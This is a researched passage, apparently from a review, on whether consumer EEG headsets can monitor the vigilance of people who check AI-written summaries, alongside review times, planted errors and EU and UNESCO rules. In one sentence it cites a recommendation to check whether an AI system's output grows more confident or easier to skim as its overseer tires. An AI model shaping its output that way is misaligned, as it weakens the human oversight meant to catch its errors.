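Software can subtract a constant delay, but a delay that varies from event to event blurs the average. If the delay varies with a standard deviation of σ seconds, a wave of frequency f keeps this share of its height:

e^(−½(2πfσ)²)

If a headset's timing varies with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, a 3 Hz wave, similar to the P300, keeps 93% of its height in the averaged signal, while an 8 Hz wave, more like the N1, keeps only 60%. Zhu and colleagues found that early responses like the N1 were larger when people caught an error in an AI-written sentence, so a headset with unsteady timing could miss that difference.

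Neither kind of delay matters for alpha power averaged over a minute, but a lost connection does. Sugden, Pham-Kim-Nghiem-Phu and colleagues (2023) report in *Remote collection of electrophysiological data with brain wearables* that devices they used disconnected at random, which ended the recording.

### Cleaning with too few channels

Independent component analysis, which can be used to remove blinks and muscle activity, can't produce more components than there are channels. Hanzal and colleagues deleted about 27 of 64 components per person. A Muse recording yields at most four, so deleting the two that contain most of the blinks and muscle activity could also remove much of the brain activity. The MindWave has only one channel, so this method can't separate its signal.

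Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *WearBCI Dataset*, which used eight dry electrodes on an OpenBCI board, a kit that hobbyists can also buy. They recorded 36 people sitting still, making small movements and walking, and removed only one or two of the eight components to avoid losing brain activity.

Liu and colleagues also tested six cleaning methods. After movements such as nodding and typing, independent component analysis left a spectrum 16.1 units from the person's resting recording, compared with 4.5 between two resting recordings. A neural network called EEGDNet reduced the distance to 9.5. But an automatic classifier labelled only 17% of the components in the network's output as brain activity, compared with 47% after independent component analysis and 68% at rest. The researchers suspect that the network removed brain signals along with the artefacts.

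The reference recording was also of people with closed eyes, who have strong alpha activity. A cleaning method could therefore score well by making a working person's EEG look more like that of someone resting with closed eyes. This would be a serious error in an attention monitor, because it would add the alpha activity that the monitor treats as a sign of inattention.

### What a "focus" score leaves out

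Emotiv's software supplies a score called Focus. *Exploration of Brain-Computer Interaction for Supporting Children’s Attention Training* used the EPOC X partly because other programs can read this score directly. It notes that users often need to train the software first. *Artificial Intelligence for the Analysis of Biometric Data from Wearables in Education* says other systems often give researchers proprietary attention or relaxation indices instead of raw EEG.

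Emotiv states that it delivers EEG without removing artefacts from the wearer's body, and that these are usually much larger than brain signals. Researchers who have the raw data can remove them afterwards. An employer who gets only the Focus score can't check whether a drop came from alpha, theta or a run of blinks. A software update could also change the formula for the score during a study.

Some devices let users save band power but not voltages. In the flight study *From signal to construct evidence*, pilots wore a Muse S in real aircraft, and the researchers recorded only band power, so they couldn't clean the signal later. The link between frontal theta and stress (a standardised coefficient of 0.36) did not change when they accounted for the blinks and jaw clenches that the device had counted. This check is reliable only if the device counts those movements correctly, and it doesn't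 cover others, such as frowning.

There is little evidence that vendor scores measure attention specifically. LaRocco and colleagues describe an experiment in which NeuroSky's "attention" and "meditation" scores changed while people did two psychological tests designed to cause stress, so the scores may have reflected stress. Mikhaylov and colleagues cite a study of month-long mindfulness training in which the Muse's own measures of successful meditation were unrelated to people's reported distress or mindfulness.

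### Three systems on the same people

*Beyond the lab* (2025) is the most relevant comparison for workplace monitoring because it tested scores for mental states as well as signal quality. Twenty-four people each used the EPOC X, Muse S and Mindtooth Touch. They watched videos, multitasked at different levels of difficulty and drove in a simulator. The order of the devices varied between people, so practice and tiredness could not consistently favour one device.

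The researchers first compared artefacts and the stability of the frequency spectrum. They then calculated scores for workload, attention, vigilance and approach–withdrawal (whether a person is drawn to something or wants to avoid it). A good score should change when the task becomes harder and agree with how much effort people say they are making.

The Mindtooth Touch had a more stable signal and fewer artefacts than the two consumer headsets. Its scores also changed more consistently with mental demand and correlated strongly with people's own ratings. Processing the consumer recordings reduced interruptions in the data, but their scores still responded less to the tasks and agreed less with the ratings than the Mindtooth's did. Although processing can remove blinks, it can't recover alpha from sites where the headset has no electrode.

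The Mindtooth Touch's advantage may come from its water-based electrodes, its parietal sites (including Pz), or its reference behind the ears. The devices differ in several of these respects at once, so the comparison doesn't show which matters most. Sampling rate can't explain the advantage, and neither can the number of electrodes, since the Mindtooth Touch has eight and the EPOC X has 14.

People's ratings of effort are also a weak standard for judging a vigilance score, because a reviewer can feel they are working hard and still miss errors. None of the study's three tasks involved searching text for rare mistakes. People wore one device at a time, so there was no way to test whether two devices would identify the same minute as inattentive.

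*Beyond the lab* nevertheless gives good reason to expect a consumer monitor to be less accurate than a research-grade one. Suppose a research-grade system correctly classifies 80% of attentive minutes and 80% of inattentive minutes, and a consumer headset doubles the variance of the readings within each state. The consumer headset would classify about 72% of each correctly. If the reviewer were inattentive 10% of the time, 23% of the consumer headset's alarms would be correct, compared with 31% of the research-grade system's.

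According to the study, consumer headsets may still suit exploratory research and non-critical applications. A company could reasonably use them to explore whether alpha tends to rise in the afternoon across a team of volunteers, but deciding which medical summaries need a second check is a much more critical use.

### Why tests of the Muse disagree

Mikhaylov and colleagues got the worst results with the Muse. They recorded 19 people sitting still for three minutes with their eyes open and three minutes with their eyes closed. In 17 of them, the channels behind the ears carried nothing recognisable as EEG, even though the app's indicators were green.

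The forehead signal looked satisfactory, but its theta and alpha power did not correlate significantly with the laboratory amplifier's. The only significant correlations were in high beta (0.46) and gamma (above 30 Hz, 0.47). Muscle activity is strong at these frequencies, so some of this agreement may reflect which people tensed their foreheads.

Mikhaylov and colleagues accept that their Muse may have been faulty. They also compared its AF7 and AF8 electrodes with laboratory electrodes at F7 and F8, which are further to the side. Even if the device was faulty, the green indicators are a problem, because someone wearing it at work would have had no other warning of the fault.

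*Resting-state EEG recorded with gel-based vs. consumer dry electrodes* found a milder version of the same problem in an experiment with usable data from 11 participants. A sample Muse recording showed bursts of alpha, but they were smaller than with the other devices. Closing the eyes significantly increased alpha at the rear electrodes of the gel system and the PSBD Headband, but not at those of the Muse. Eye movements also made up a larger share of the Muse's signal.

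Cannard, Wahbeh and Delorme, in *Validating the wearable MUSE headset for EEG spectral analysis*, got much better results. They cleaned people's skin with alcohol, dampened the electrodes, inspected the raw signal and used the ears as the reference, as in the formula above. Among the 37 people they kept in the analysis, the Muse's alpha power correlated at 0.87 with that of a 64-channel laboratory system, and its theta power at 0.73. People kept their eyes closed during the one-minute recordings.

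Mikhaylov and colleagues would almost certainly have seen a correlation of 0.87 in their data if the Muse had performed as well for them as it did for Cannard and colleagues. The preparation, the reference, the headset model (Cannard and colleagues used one from 2016) or a fault could explain the difference. A reviewer could moisten the electrodes each morning, but couldn't change the reference without access to the raw voltages.

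Even a correlation of 0.87 across people is limited evidence that the Muse can monitor vigilance. People with strong alpha on the laboratory system also tended to have strong alpha on the Muse, but this doesn't show that the Muse tracks the smaller rises and falls in one person's alpha over a shift.

### Would the same person get the same reading tomorrow?

Cannard and colleagues found that the Muse's alpha readings were highly consistent within a recording (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They calculated this from eleven four-second blocks, so it is weak evidence that readings would match the next day.

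The evidence across days is less favourable. *Resting-state EEG recorded with gel-based vs. consumer dry electrodes* cites a 2017 study by Ratti and colleagues that found low reliability between Muse measurements taken on different days. *Evaluating portable EEG* notes that Ratti and colleagues could compare their four systems at only one common site, on the forehead.

Test–retest reliability, r, is the correlation between two recordings of the same people. If SD is the standard deviation of alpha power between people, the typical random difference between two recordings of one person is

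SD × √[2(1 − r)]

Suppose alpha power varies across people with a standard deviation of 4 decibels. The typical difference between two recordings of the same person is then 1.8 decibels (about 51% in power) if reliability is 0.9, and 3.1 decibels (about 104%) if it is 0.7. The 36% rise in alpha during Scanlon and colleagues' driving task would be smaller than either difference. A monitor that compared a reviewer's alpha with last week's baseline could easily miss such a rise, or show one caused by a slightly different headband position.

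Recording a new baseline at the start of each shift would avoid much of this error. But the reviewer might already be tired then, and the headset's contact with the skin may get better or worse during the day.

### What consumer devices do well

Drowsiness detection is the best-supported use. LaRocco and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of headsets that cost less than $1,000, about 27 of which reported accuracy. The lowest accuracy was 31%, with a MindWave, and the next lowest was 79.4%, with OpenBCI equipment. However, LaRocco and colleagues looked specifically for successful systems, and they warn that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. The studies also defined drowsiness and calculated accuracy in different ways.

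Ear devices have produced good results too. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices* describes a system with dry in-ear electrodes that identified drowsiness with about 93% accuracy in 35 hours of recordings from nine people. That sample is too small to show how the system would perform on a workforce.

Drowsiness is easier to detect than inattention because closing the eyes changes both the alpha rhythm and the electrical signals from the eyes. Zheng and Lu estimated eye closure better from forehead eye signals than from EEG, so even a device with no electrodes at the back of the head might estimate it well. LaRocco and colleagues report that Wexler and Thibault, in a critical review, accepted that consumer headsets might detect drowsiness but found them unreliable for other brain states.

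Consumer devices can also record event-related potentials. Sugden and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Krigolson and colleagues in which the Muse and a clinical system produced nearly identical P300 and N200 waves in 60 people. In a later study of 1,000 people, measures from the Muse correlated with how mentally tired people felt. That is encouraging for research on fatigue, but even a weak correlation can be statistically significant in a sample that large. Trained researchers were present in both studies.

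Results for Emotiv's devices are also mixed, but better than their reputation among some researchers suggests. *Performance of the Emotiv Epoc headset for P300-based applications* found that a system using the headset to detect the P300 worked well above chance, and that eye and muscle artefacts did not explain its success. Sugden and colleagues note that it still did significantly worse than a medical device. In *Comparing aperiodic activity in consumer-grade and research-grade EEG*, van Bueren, van Hoogmoed and colleagues (2026) used the EPOC X with 93 schoolchildren and judged its measurements of aperiodic activity reliable. Lower aperiodic activity was associated with better mathematics results, as in earlier research with laboratory equipment. This supports using the headset to study differences between people, which is easier than detecting a lapse in one person's vigilance.

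Emotiv's EPOC Flex has 32 saline electrodes that researchers can place where they want. In *A validation of Emotiv EPOC Flex saline for EEG and ERP research*, the P300 it recorded was equivalent to that from a laboratory system. The brain's response to a flickering image was less clear, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.0 on the Flex and 19.9 on the laboratory system, but still easy to detect. *Evaluating portable EEG* also found weaker alpha and flicker effects with the Flex, but the headset detected all the expected responses and cost about a tenth as much as the other systems. A headset with electrodes over the visual areas might therefore detect a reviewer's attention to a flickering part of the screen, as in the laboratory work on lapses.

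### Which problems better hardware could solve

Comparisons of headsets that have well-placed electrodes suggest that low price isn't the main obstacle. The PSBD Headband has only four dry electrodes, but two of them are at O1 and O2. In Mikhaylov and colleagues' comparison, its alpha power at those sites correlated at 0.90 with that of the laboratory amplifier. The correlation was lower for theta, at 0.71, and only 0.32 for high beta.

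*An Out-of-the-Lab Evaluation of Dry EEG Technology* found that dry research caps gave a signal comparable to that of wet ones in difficult real-world conditions, provided that researchers dealt with artefacts. But the participants were imagining movements rather than doing a vigilance task, and a full cap gives software far more channels than a headband does.

A manufacturer could therefore build a better headset for reviewers by adding electrodes at Fz, Pz and the back of the head, moving the reference off the forehead, showing the impedance and giving users the raw data. It could also publish the formula for its attention score. None of these changes would require a scientific breakthrough, though electrode pins that reach through hair might be hard to tolerate all day.

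EEG signals would be ambiguous even with better hardware. A rise in alpha or theta can come from thought or effort as well as sleepiness, and muscles produce activity at the same frequencies as beta. A company that replaced its headbands with research caps would therefore get cleaner readings that were still hard to interpret.

### Eight hours at a desk

Desk work involves less movement than walking or flying, which should reduce interference with the EEG signal. Liu and colleagues recorded people typing, moving their eyes, stretching their arms, nodding and shaking their heads. Light activities raised EEG power slightly across the spectrum, and larger head movements raised it more. But each action lasted only ten seconds at a time, and the researchers checked the electrodes before each type of session and repositioned any with poor contact.

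Even a small artefact can mislead a monitor if it varies with the work. A reviewer who finds many errors types more comments than one who approves everything. If typing raises beta, the first reviewer will score higher on the engagement index, even if both read equally carefully.

When a headset's reference is on the forehead, eye movements during reading can add to measured theta. People move their eyes roughly four times a second as they read, which is at the lower edge of the theta band. Measured theta might therefore fall when a reviewer stops moving through the text, but it would be a crude measure of eye movement, not brain activity.

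Jaw tension mainly affects beta. In the earlier table of engagement readings, a clenched jaw hid a doubling of alpha. Devices in or around the ears are close to the jaw muscles. *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* shows large artefacts from head movements and further contamination from chewing. A reviewer who eats at their desk or talks to a colleague could therefore spoil several minutes of data.

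Researchers could use an open dataset from Lee and colleagues to measure how much blinking, jaw clenching and head movements change alpha on each device, and whether the reading returns to normal afterwards. Thirty people wore four consumer devices, including a Muse 2 and a MindWave Mobile 2, as well as a research-grade system, and rested before and after each task. Participants moved on request, whereas a reviewer's jaw may tighten gradually over an afternoon.

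Long wear affects wet and dry electrodes differently. Sugden and colleagues cite research in which dry electrodes gave weaker signals at first but were more stable over time, because gel and saline dry out. Someone wearing an EPOC X for a full shift would probably have to re-wet the electrodes, which could change the readings halfway through the day. Dry electrodes don't need re-wetting, but Dehais and colleagues report significant discomfort after about an hour. Taking the headset off during breaks would help, but the electrodes could land in slightly different places each time the reviewer put it back on.

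Some people's recordings will be unusable. The losses below come from sessions that researchers supervised, most of them far shorter than a shift:

| Study | Equipment | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
| *Resting-state EEG recorded with gel-based vs. consumer dry electrodes* | Muse, PSBD devices and a gel system | 6 of 30 people, because of mains interference |
| Cannard and colleagues | Muse and a 64-channel system | 3 of 40 people |
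| Mikhaylov and colleagues | Muse S | Ear channels in 17 of 19 people |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Strip of gel electrodes around the ear | Forehead channel in 6 of 27 people |
| Hanzal and colleagues | 64-channel system | 7 of 41 people |

Leaving out the Muse S that may have been faulty, between 8% and 22% of people lost some or all of their data, which would be roughly two to four people in a team of 20 reviewers. Researchers can exclude these participants and analyse the rest, but an employer would have reviewers at work with no usable attention score.

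Poor signal may affect some reviewers more than others. Thick or braided hair makes good contact harder at the central and parietal sites that most of the indices use, and a rigid headset won't fit every head. If a company sent work for a second check whenever the signal was poor, the same reviewers could have their decisions questioned repeatedly because of their hair or head shape. If it treated a missing signal as normal attention, it would be assuming what the headset was supposed to measure.

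## Would an attention signal improve review, and would cheaper signals do as well?

Even an accurate headset would reduce missed errors only if the company responded effectively when readings showed low attention, such as by giving the reviewer a break or having a colleague recheck recent items. The company would also have to show that the headset works better than a fixed schedule of breaks and rechecks, or than the records that review software already keeps.

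### What should happen after an alarm?

A break is the obvious response, since Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026) reviews 52 studies of 18 ways to maintain vigilance, from naps and chewing gum to electrical brain stimulation. Only two tested breaks, and five tested changes to the task. Prendez rated breaks among the easiest methods to keep up without outside help. But the review left out studies that found no significant effect, so it can't show how often each method fails.

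A company can schedule five minutes' rest every hour without measuring anything. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Modulatory Effect of tDCS Onset Timing in Alleviating Vigilance Decrement*, cite evidence that rest helps far more early in a decline in vigilance than later, so an alarm triggered only by clear signs of inattention may come too late.

In their own experiment, Pan and colleagues applied a weak current to the heads of students doing a 20-minute number task. Sensitivity (d′) held up better when the current began after eight minutes than when it began at the start. The delay was the same for everyone because they based it on the average alpha power of five people in a pilot study, not on each student's live EEG.

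False alarms also limit what a company can do in response to an alarm. The monitor described earlier, which classified 80% of minutes correctly, raised about 124 alarms in an eight-hour shift. A five-minute break after each would take more than ten hours.

Rotation to other work suits a bored reviewer better than an exhausted one. Slowing the queue gives the reviewer more time per item, though it may also make the work duller.

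Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models*, proposes changing the AI's output instead. A language model would receive EEG and eye-tracking data, and when the user's attention dropped, it would shorten its paragraphs and highlight key points. This might suit a student, but a reviewer needs the detail that shorter paragraphs could leave out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends checking whether an AI system's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, because such output could further weaken oversight.

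A second check of items reviewed during an alarm is more promising, because a false alarm costs only a few minutes of a colleague's time. Suppose a reviewer is inattentive for 10% of items and misses 75% of the errors in them, but misses only 25% of the errors in the rest. Overall, they miss 30%. If the monitor flags 80% of the inattentively reviewed items and 20% of the others, a colleague would recheck 78 of the 300 items:

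| Items that get a second check | Number per shift | Share of the missed errors they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 78 | 26% |
| Flagged by the 80% monitor | 78 | 35% |
| Flagged by a consumer headset that is right 72% of the time | 97 | 39% |

With six errors per shift, the reviewer misses 1.8 on average. Even if the colleague caught every error they saw, rechecking the 78 flagged items instead of 78 random ones would find only one more error every six shifts. The monitor adds so little because three-quarters of the misses happen while the reviewer is attentive. The company might do better by rechecking the items where an error would do the most harm, such as every summary that contains a dose.

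### Letting EEG decide who does the work

A closed-loop system changes a task in response to a signal from the person doing it. *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) describes one that switched parts of a flight task between manual and automatic control. Under negative feedback, the system gives the person more to do when engagement falls and less when it rises, which should keep engagement stable. Positive feedback does the opposite and should make engagement unstable.

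Pope and colleagues tested people under both negative and positive feedback and chose the engagement index, β/(α + θ), because it showed the expected stability and instability more strongly than the other candidate indices. This is evidence that the index responds to how much the person has to do, but not that people perform better with the system.

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, describes three later experiments in which people did get better at tracking, which meant using a joystick to keep a moving circle on a target. Bailey and colleagues then tested whether the benefit extended to noticing automation failures, which is closer to reviewing.

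Forty students did the tracking task while managing fuel and watching four gauges. An automated system corrected most abnormal readings, and the students had to press a key when it failed to. For half the students, the tracking switched between manual and automatic according to their own EEG engagement index. Each of the others received the same schedule of switches as one student in the first group, regardless of their own EEG. This yoked control matters because any change of task might relieve monotony.

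Students whose own EEG controlled the switching caught 87% of the failures, compared with 77% in the yoked group, but the difference was not significant. With about 18 students per group in the analysis and widely spread scores, the true effect could plausibly be anything from 8 percentage points worse to 27 points better. Tracking and fuel management were slightly worse with EEG control, but those differences were not significant either.

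The only significant benefit was for students who were inclined to trust automation. In the yoked group, those students remembered fewer readings from other displays than less trusting students did, but the gap largely disappeared with EEG control. This was one of many comparisons, so the result needs replication.

In a second experiment without EEG, students could press a button to automate the tracking for ten seconds. They managed fuel worse than a yoked group and rated their workload higher (73 versus 61 out of 100). Deciding when to get help seems to have been an extra task, which is a point in favour of automatic triggers. But asking for a break once an hour would be much less of a burden than pressing a button for every ten seconds of help.

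### Air traffic controllers who got their work back

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon*, tested a closed loop on 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers, who supervised simulated traffic in two 45-minute sessions. In one, automation stayed at its highest level throughout. In the other, the system checked an EEG vigilance score every five minutes and reduced the automation if the score had been mostly low. The controllers then had to give aircraft instructions by hand, watch a larger area and answer questions about the traffic. The system also highlighted aircraft they had not looked at for a while.

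The adaptive session looked better on several measures:

| Measure | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average EEG vigilance score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Time classified as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in the score from the first five minutes to the last | 50% | 21% |
| Typical time before looking at a new aircraft | 4–5 seconds | 4 seconds |

The first two rows are weak evidence of better vigilance because the score that triggered the extra work was also the outcome measure. Di Flumeri and colleagues had trained the score on a 15-minute session, labelling the first five minutes high vigilance and the last five low, so it could have picked up anything that changed between those periods. The controllers also answered two questions in the first five minutes, so the score may partly reflect how active they were, which the extra work would increase whether or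 not it improved vigilance.

The faster first looks are more convincing because they don't depend on EEG, though the highlighting may have shortened the longest delays. Controllers also looked at slightly fewer points per second in the adaptive session. Di Flumeri and colleagues interpret this as more careful processing, but they acknowledge that more looks could have indicated closer monitoring. Ratings of mind wandering and workload did not differ significantly.

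Di Flumeri and colleagues did not include a yoked control. They say that randomly timed switches would probably have helped too, though less, and they recommend testing this. They also could not measure the controllers' performance, because the controllers had nothing to do under full automation. They nevertheless write in the abstract that performance measures confirmed the results. Four of the researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company whose staff had patented a method of estimating mental states.

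The right response also depends on whether a person has too little to do or too much. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* tested a system that gave 12 student controllers more automation when their workload was high, and their workload fell. A reviewer struggling with a difficult summary may need similar help, but one who has just approved 40 easy replies may need a more demanding task. A system that confused these two states would give harder work to someone already overloaded, or easier work to someone who has too little to do.

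### An agent that learns from what people recognise

A newer approach uses EEG to work out which items a person has recognised as important. Li, He and colleagues tested it in *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026), using an extended-reality game where players shot enemy spaceships and spared friendly ones. When a player first looked at a ship, software estimated from the EEG whether they had recognised it as an enemy. An AI agent used these estimates and the player's shots to learn what enemies looked like, then pointed out others.

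In replays of recorded games, the agent gave consistently correct cues in 97% of rounds when it had shots and EEG, and in 79% when it had only shots. In live play the figures were 99% and 97%, so the shots, which required nothing extra to record, were nearly enough on their own.

The players' own results are harder to interpret. These are the enemies they hit per minute in the first live experiment:

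| Help | First three rounds | Last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Agent using shots | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Agent using shots and EEG | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Cues that were always correct | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that only the group with EEG improved significantly during the session. But its improvement exceeded that of the shots-only group by 0.6 hits per minute, less than the standard error of that difference (about 0.7). Players without help hit the most enemies throughout. The groups had eight to 12 players each and started at different levels, so the table doesn't show that the cues did harm, but it also isn't good evidence that EEG improved play.

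EEG helped more clearly when the enemies' appearance changed without warning. The agent with EEG gave reliable cues again after 54 seconds on average, compared with 69 seconds for the agent without it. Players had presumably begun to recognise the new enemies before they shot any.

A review system could use the same method to flag an approval when the reviewer's brain had responded to a wrong dose, but it could help only with errors that the reviewer had at least partly noticed. Software has been less successful with the hallucinations that people miss in AI-written sentences. Li and colleagues' system also doesn't estimate whether a player's vigilance is falling.

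### What review software already records

Several cheaper signals need no headset:

| Signal | What it measures | Delay | Cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Brain activity that may accompany drowsiness or inattention | Seconds to minutes | Headset, fitting and calibration | Clench the jaw, which can raise the engagement index |
| Review time | How long an item stays open | One item | Almost nothing | Leave the item open |
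| Approval streaks | Willingness to approve | Dozens of items | Almost nothing | Reject an item now and then |
| Mouse and gaze | Which parts of the item the reviewer reaches | Seconds | Little for a mouse, more for an eye tracker | Scroll or look without reading |
| Planted errors | Share of known errors caught | Days or weeks for one person | Writing realistic errors and removing them | Share the answers, or reject too much |

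Review time is most informative at the extremes. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word summary takes 96 seconds to read. If someone approves it after 15 seconds, they almost certainly haven't read all of it, and no EEG reading would make that clearer. Moderate changes in review time are much less informative, since experts reading mammograms sped up without detecting fewer cancers.

Long runs of approvals are normal when errors are rare. The reviewer in the first example rejected 13 of 300 items. If those rejections fell at random, a shift would contain slightly more than one run of at least 50 approvals on average, so an alarm after 50 approvals in a row would go off on most days even if the reviewer never lost attention. Reviewers of AI-written code also became more likely to approve it over several months, perhaps because the code had improved.

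Mouse records can show whether a reviewer opened the source document. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether people look for more evidence when more is at stake. An eye tracker can also show that the reviewer never looked at the dose, which is more specific than a low attention score and identifies what to recheck. It can't show whether a reviewer who looked at the dose understood it. Combining eye tracking with EEG has made some vigilance classifiers more accurate, but gaze may be more useful to a supervisor as a record of what the reviewer read than as a sign of alertness.

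Prendez tested other sensors on healthcare workers, who judged whether each of 60 heart recordings showed a heart attack, with up to 15 seconds per recording. The models used data from a wristband and an eye tracker, along with room temperature and how well people had slept, but no EEG. The most accurate model's predictions of response time were typically off by about a second. However, the models did not predict how many heart attacks people missed, so a fast, careless reader would have counted as vigilant.

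### Planted errors measure the outcome itself

Airport security already plants errors for screeners to find, using software called threat image projection. The software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that it was artificial, and if not, a message that they missed it. A supervisor can therefore count how many of these threats each screener catches instead of guessing from signs of alertness.

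A company could do the same with AI outputs by changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams in some summaries and restoring the correct version before anyone used them. The result is direct but imprecise. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. A standard formula for the 95% interval around an observed proportion p from n errors is

{p + z²/(2n) ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)]} / (1 + z²/n)

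where z is 1.96. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The reviewer could be missing half the errors or only about one in seven.

At six planted errors a shift, collecting 20 takes more than three shifts, and collecting the 80 needed to narrow the interval to roughly 10 percentage points either side takes about 13. Finding out whether one person gets worse during the day takes longer. If their true detection rate fell from 70% in the first half of each shift to 50% in the second, the company would need about 180 planted errors, or 30 shifts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. But a team of 20 reviewers would face 120 planted errors a day, so the company could quickly measure the whole team's detection rate.

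*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is a poor trigger, because with six planted errors per shift, a good reviewer who catches 85% of them will still miss at least one on 62% of shifts. The misses are more useful for deciding when the whole team should take breaks, or which types of error reviewers need training to recognise.

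Planted errors also change the work. Adding six items with errors to a shift that already has six raises the error rate from 2% to about 4%, which may make reviewers less reluctant to reject. Telling reviewers immediately about each miss, as airports do, might also reduce the decline in detection. Both effects would improve review, but the measured detection rate would then be higher than the rate without planted errors.

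The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the company plants only wrong doses, it won't learn whether reviewers notice missing allergies, and reviewers might start to check only the doses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that this kind of monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are judged by it. A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so the company would also have to count false alarms.

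EEG could complement planted errors because it gives a faster, though indirect, sign of lapses that planted errors measure directly. An experiment could test whether timing breaks by EEG raises the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. One group could take breaks when their EEG indicated inattention, a second at the same times as a partner in the first group, a third when they began reviewing implausibly fast, and a fourth on a fixed schedule. If the first group caught no more of the planted errors than the second, the headset would be adding nothing. To detect an improvement from 70% to 75% between two groups, each would need about 1,250 planted errors, or around 21 reviewers working ten shifts each, and more if reviewers differed a lot.

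### Objections to monitoring brains at work

An EEG recording can contain more than an employer needs to know. It can help identify a person and may show signs of a neurological condition or the effects of medication. Processing the signal on the headset and discarding the voltages would reduce the privacy risk, but it would prevent anyone from checking whether a low score came from a loose electrode.

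Consent is difficult because employees depend on their employer. European data protection authorities consider it unlikely that employees can freely consent to having their data processed. An employer can make the headset optional, but employees may still wear it if they think refusing will make them look as if they have something to hide.

Monitoring could also penalise people for being tired. New parents, people with sleep disorders and those on night shifts would probably trigger more alarms, even if they caught as many errors as their colleagues. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that an employer could reuse monitoring data to evaluate performance. Such reuse would give reviewers a reason to hide the tiredness that the safety system is meant to detect.

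Defenders of monitoring can reply that a missed dosing error may kill a patient, and that society accepts fatigue monitoring for drivers and pilots. This is a reasonable argument for a monitor that works, but weak support for one that hasn't been shown to reduce errors. An alert that only the wearer sees would answer much of the objection about penalties. The reviewer could take a break or recheck the last few items, and the employer could judge the scheme by how many planted errors the team catches, without seeing anyone's brain data.

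Tracking review times and planting errors are also forms of surveillance, and employers can misuse them. But they measure the work, while EEG records signals from the worker's body, which can also reflect thoughts and feelings unrelated to the work.

### What the EU and UNESCO texts allow

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introductory recitals list emotions such as happiness, anger and excitement. They exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, and with them systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A system that estimates only how tired a reviewer is therefore falls outside the ban.

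The Act's treatment of attention monitoring is less clear, because it lists attention as neither an emotion nor a physical state. Under the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. An employer could argue that detecting lapses in attention is closer to detecting fatigue, but a score based on boredom or interest would be hard to defend. Emotiv's consumer software scores excitement as well as focus, and the Act lists excitement as an emotion.

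Under the guidelines, the safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, not property, so it might allow monitoring of someone who checks medical summaries but not someone who checks refunds. Article 14's requirement for effective human oversight doesn't override the ban. Even a permitted system can count as high-risk under the Act if the employer uses it to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, which brings further duties, such as telling workers about it.

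UNESCO's member states adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build data profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. A voluntary fatigue alert that only the reviewer sees is much easier to reconcile with this than an attention score on a supervisor's screen.
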